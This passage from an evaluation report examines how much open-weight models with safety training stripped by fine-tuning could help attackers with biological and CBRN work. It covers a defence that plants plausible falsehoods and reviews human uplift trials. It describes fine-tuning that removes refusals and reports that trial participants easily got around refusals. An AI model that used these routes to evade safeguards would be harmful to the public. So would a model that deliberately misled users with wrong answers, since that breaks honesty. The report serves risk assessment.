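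Hazardous training data from an outside source also weakened the defence. After the defended Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned on 100 unchecked answers from that source, the share of its answers with a fatal flaw fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical details it got right rose from 16% to 38%. An undefended model with the same training dropped from 53% to 38% of critical details right, so the new data explains most of the result. When Russinovich falsified the training answers, the defended model didn't recover at all and the undefended one fell to 16%, because both models had learned what was in the data, whether or not it was correct.

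Fine-tuning on harmless material gave a more misleading result. It halved the rate of fatal flaws, to 42%, but the share of correct details stayed at 16%, because the model's answers had become vaguer. The knowledge was still in the weights, since the defence had not lowered WMDP scores. So a tester can't conclude that a model never had the knowledge just because harmless training fails to bring it back. The harmless training also made the undefended model worse, which may partly explain why it failed here.

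A defence like this would make several of the tests described earlier misleading. FAR.AI's measure, which multiplies accuracy on WMDP by compliance, would give the stripped model a very high danger score even if most of its written answers were wrong. Someone who graded only the written answers could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Testers would need to know about the defence, or run both kinds of test, to interpret either score.

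Russinovich also reports side effects. The released gpt-oss-20b, with its refusals intact, gave a specific wrong answer to harmless questions on laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often than before. Wrong answers can also be more dangerous than right ones. His audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He says safe deployment would need closer supervision of the false content than he has shown.

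People who download an altered model for innocent reasons could also get confident falsehoods without knowing why. The defence is only useful for a new release, because an attacker who can get an undefended copy of the same model can use that instead. By design, it doesn't affect jailbreaks, which don't change the weights.

### How much training it took to open the gap

Two stripped models could each score 30 points higher than their released versions for different reasons. One might have been capable at release but trained to refuse, so that training on a few dozen examples of compliance was enough to raise its score, as in FAR.AI's tests of Llama. The other might have lacked much of the knowledge until an attacker trained it for thousands of steps on specialist papers. A table that gave only the two scores would make the releases look equally risky.

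The amount of training needed to produce a dangerous capability also indicates who could produce it. Restoring suppressed knowledge takes little data, and sometimes any ordinary text will do, but to teach a model knowledge it lacks, someone must first find the material and be able to tell good from bad. The computing may cost less than $100 in either case.

A useful report of a worst-case test would give the score at several points during training, describe the training data, and include a control model that never learned the hazardous material. OpenAI's biology results for gpt-oss do not meet this standard. *Deep Ignorance* notes that Wallace and colleagues describe extensive fine-tuning without reporting the number of examples or steps, so outsiders cannot tell how much fine-tuning the model needed to reach its final scores.

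## What trials with people say about uplift

Test scores alone can't show how much a stripped model would help an attacker, so researchers also run uplift trials. These compare novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet. In recent trials, models helped novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems and helped them plan an attack in one of four domains. The models had no clear effect on whether novices finished a sequence of laboratory work.

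### The steps between a score and an attack

The argument from a higher test score to a more dangerous attacker has four steps:

1. Without its refusals, the model gives better answers to dangerous questions.
2. A person using the model solves problems or writes plans they couldn't have managed with the internet alone.
3. That person can do the laboratory work the plan calls for.
4. They also manage everything else an attack requires.

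The last step involves several tasks. In her interview with RAND, Steph Guerra says an attacker would have to obtain materials, develop and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She describes technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

Comparisons of safeguarded and stripped models measure only the first step. Trials with people have measured the second step, and one large trial has measured part of the third with harmless materials. Nobody can ethically test the fourth, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. No trial has followed the same people from one step to the next.

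Some developers caution that benchmark scores do not establish whether a model improves a user's performance in experiments. Reflection AI does so in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports that its open-weight model Beam scores 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 33%.

Gains at separate steps can multiply. Suppose 20% of would-be attackers can write a workable plan, 6% of those can do the laboratory work, and 10% of those succeed at the rest. Then 12 in 10,000 complete every step. If a model raises the first figure to 50% and the second to 9%, the total rises to 45 in 10,000, almost four times as many. But this assumes that people who needed a model to write their plan are as good in the laboratory as those who didn't, and they may well be worse.

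### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much models help novices with work done entirely on a computer. The team, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

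Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. The effect is large by either measure, but a rise from 5% to 18% multiplies the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) by about 4.2 and accuracy by only 3.6.

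On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts scored 22.2% without models and with only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The only task without uplift was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. Both groups had received the key research paper, and the team suspects that this meant they had to read the source rather than search for it. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding the right source, which a better-prepared attacker wouldn't need.

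Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A model's test score can therefore greatly overstate how much it helps a novice. But novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the gap comes from how people used the models. The gap could shrink as people learn to use the models, even if the models don't change.

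Safeguards seem to have hindered participants very little. The study reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes mainly from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and someone could have met a refusal without mentioning it. The percentage also can't be a simple share of the 57 participants, because it matches a count out of 77, as do several others in the paper. The analysis probably counted some people more than once.

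The trial had no group using the same models without safeguards, so it can't show how much more help a stripped model would have given. It does show that people could get substantial help from models with safeguards. Scale AI concludes in its summary that users can easily recognise refusals and get around them, and suggests that plausible wrong answers might deter misuse better. Russinovich's defence for stripped models also relies on plausible wrong answers, but the trial didn't test that idea.

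### Amazon's trial of attack planning

Planning an attack takes more than answering biology questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), an Amazon study, tested planning directly. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

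For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course without finishing a degree in the subject. Each received a scenario that specified a fictional attacker's life story, budget, weapon and target, so the trial couldn't measure how much a model might help someone choose a weapon or target.

Amazon and its partner, Nemesys Insights, divided the participants into three groups. The first group planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise their plans for four hours with a model. The second group worked for one day with only the internet. The third group also worked for one day but had the model from the start.

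The researchers used this design to estimate two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is help in making a plan from scratch, which they measured by comparing the group that started with the model against everyone who started without it. Revisionist uplift is help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the returning group's second-day plans with their first-day plans.

The trial can't separate revisionist uplift from the effect of extra time, because nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a piece of work when they get four more hours and a night to think about it, so some of any improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time. The generative estimate doesn't have this problem.

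Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality improved by 10% or more of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The improvement also had to appear in both the generative and revisionist comparisons. Only the radiological domain met this standard.

| Domain | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Material uplift |
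|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | not rated | No |

In the nuclear scenario, the attacker had to steal and smuggle material, so the 8% refers to delivering that material. The middle columns give estimates for plans written or revised with the model.

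Good answers from the model are only loosely connected to better plans, as the chemical and radiological rows show. The experts rated the model's instruction about equally highly in both domains, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one. A test that graded only the model's answers would have missed the difference.

The estimated chances of success are safer to use for comparing plans than as forecasts. The thresholds come from how often past plots succeeded. The threshold for delivering a radiological weapon is only 7%, because 3 of 42 known plots led to use, while the threshold for biology is 26%. The estimates are for plans written with the model and don't subtract what people could do without it, so exceeding a threshold isn't by itself evidence of uplift. The experts also gave the radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, although none of the 42 real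 plots had caused 100 or more casualties.

Requiring both generative and revisionist uplift could also hide a real effect. In at least one domain, the two results moved significantly in opposite directions. Under Amazon's rule, this counts as no material uplift, but an attacker could use the model in whichever way helps. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science.

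The absence of confirmed uplift in biology is only moderately reassuring. With 49 people starting with the model and 90 starting without it, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, and correcting for multiple tests meant the effect had to be larger still. The trial could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

### What Amazon's retest can show

After the trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues say that the changed model fell below their thresholds in "follow-up testing using the same TEC framework" (TEC stands for threshold exceedance criteria). This result would be strong evidence that the safeguards worked if new participants wrote plans with the changed model.

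The paper doesn't say whether Amazon repeated the trial with the changed model. The framework calls for human planners and expert graders, which suggests that it did. But the paper reports no participant count or scores for the retest, and it describes human grading as costly. Amazon may have used a lighter method, such as having experts question the changed model and apply the same criteria. The claim that the model passed is hard to weigh without knowing which method Amazon used.

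An earlier Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question. It describes a study by Nemesys Insights with nearly 800 participants that also found uplift only in the radiological domain. This was probably the same trial, though neither paper says so and the numbers of participants differ. The report mentions stronger filters and monitoring but no new training or retest.

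Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average, and about 82% on the biology part of WMDP. The trial did not confirm uplift in biological planning. If the trial used the same model that took these tests, high test scores may not translate into uplift.

If Amazon did repeat the trial with people, it may be able to compare how well they plan with a model before and after it gets stronger safeguards, a comparison missing from Anthropic's Opus 4 acquisition trial. The difference in plan quality would be a measure of the safety gap. Someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards might still recover much of the original uplift.

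### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested physical laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, rather than written plans. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups: 77 could use models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The trial ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

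The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks.

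Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the difference means very little, and two more in the model group would have reversed it. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

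The trial was too small for such a hard sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The individual tasks show more sign of an effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

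After the trial, the team combined the evidence from all the tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes both a small harm and a large benefit. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

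The gains don't seem to have multiplied from task to task. If each of the three main tasks had become 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence of tasks would have become almost three times as likely to succeed. The same statistical model estimated that it became only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. DNA assembly may be part of the reason, because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the model group did slightly worse on that task alone.

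### Were the safeguards on?

Hong and colleagues say the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". This means the filters around the models were off, not that the models had lost their safety training. The main account doesn't mention participants using helpful-only versions, so the models may still have been able to refuse.

Refusals probably made little difference. Growing a common cell line or assembling ordinary DNA is routine work in thousands of laboratories, and the participants had no harmful purpose to reveal, so the models had as little reason to refuse as gpt-oss did on ProtocolQA. The trial is therefore a fairly good guide to how much stripped versions of the same models would help with these techniques, but it can't show how much they would help with a dangerous agent, where the safeguarded models would be more likely to refuse.

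The state of a model's safeguards affects what each trial can show about a stripped version. If people get a lot of help from a model that still refuses, the stripped version should help at least as much, unless stripping has damaged it. If they get no help, the refusals could be the reason, and the stripped version might help more.

| Trial | What people produced | Safeguards during the trial | What it can show about a stripped model |
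|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers and computer-based designs | On | A minimum level of help with similar tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans | Not stated | A rough estimate of help with planning |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Filters off, safety training probably on | A fairly direct estimate for harmless techniques |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Acquisition plans | Off (helpful-only model) | A direct estimate of help with planning |

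Amazon's trial probably shows roughly what a model without safeguards could do. In every domain, at least 96% of the plans made with the model drew on conversations in which it gave scientific or technical instruction. Any safeguards in place therefore didn't stop most people from getting some technical help, though they may have blocked the most dangerous parts.

None of these four trials reports results for people using the same model with and without its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list one earlier trial that seems to have done this. In 2024, Anthropic ran a three-group trial with 30 experts, using both an ordinary version of Claude 3 and a helpful-only one, and found no significant uplift. With about ten people in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Claude 3 was also a much weaker model, so it may have had little dangerous capability for its refusals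 to hide.

All four trials also use internet access as their baseline, so they can't measure marginal risk. Measuring it would require a comparison group that uses the best stripped models attackers can already download.

### Why the effect might stay small

The laboratory results fit the view that a lack of physical skill limits novices more than a lack of information does. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Seeing how someone handles a flask may teach more than reading about it. People who used the models more heavily didn't do better at cell culture, although they would be expected to if more advice meant more success.

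Novices in the trial had access to strong models, including o3. According to a post by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices could ask it anything they liked, but most still failed to complete the sequence. They may not have known what to ask, or may not have noticed when an answer was wrong.

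The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials, avoid attention or combine all the steps into one project. If a model gives little help with those parts, it could have a smaller effect on the whole project than on a single task.

### Why the trials can't rule out a large effect

The same results don't rule out a much larger effect today. Nearly all the models in the laboratory trial came out before July 2025. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Open-weight models have since overtaken the models of that period on at least some tests. Models alone scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while Reflection AI reports 59.3% for Kimi K3. The two teams may have run the test differently, but the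 current open models that an attacker could strip probably have better biological knowledge than the participants' models had.

Better models could also remove some of the obstacles seen in the trial. A model that designs DNA reliably would help with the task where the 2025 models made the most damaging mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. They also say their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", the phrase Wallace and colleagues used for their fine-tuning study. Participants in the trial had only four hours of training in using a model, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

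Studies of complete novices may miss the largest effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no clear sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but it could test this only for cell culture, and few of its participants had much experience. Amazon excluded people with more training from its trial because it judged them already capable without a model. Someone who has laboratory skills but lacks one piece of specialised knowledge might benefit a great deal from a stripped model, and neither trial would detect this.

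The review also suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. The difference between the Scale AI and laboratory results supports this only loosely, because the two teams measured success differently. As more laboratory work moves to automated equipment and outside contractors, gains in computer-based work could matter more in practice.

A larger laboratory trial could narrow the uncertainty, but it would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, a trial would need about 315 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At 156 hours per person, two groups would need nearly 100,000 hours of laboratory time. A trial comparing a safeguarded model with its stripped version might need even more people, since the difference is likely to be smaller than between a model and no model. Researchers could reduce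 the cost by recording how far each participant gets, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people complete early steps than finish.
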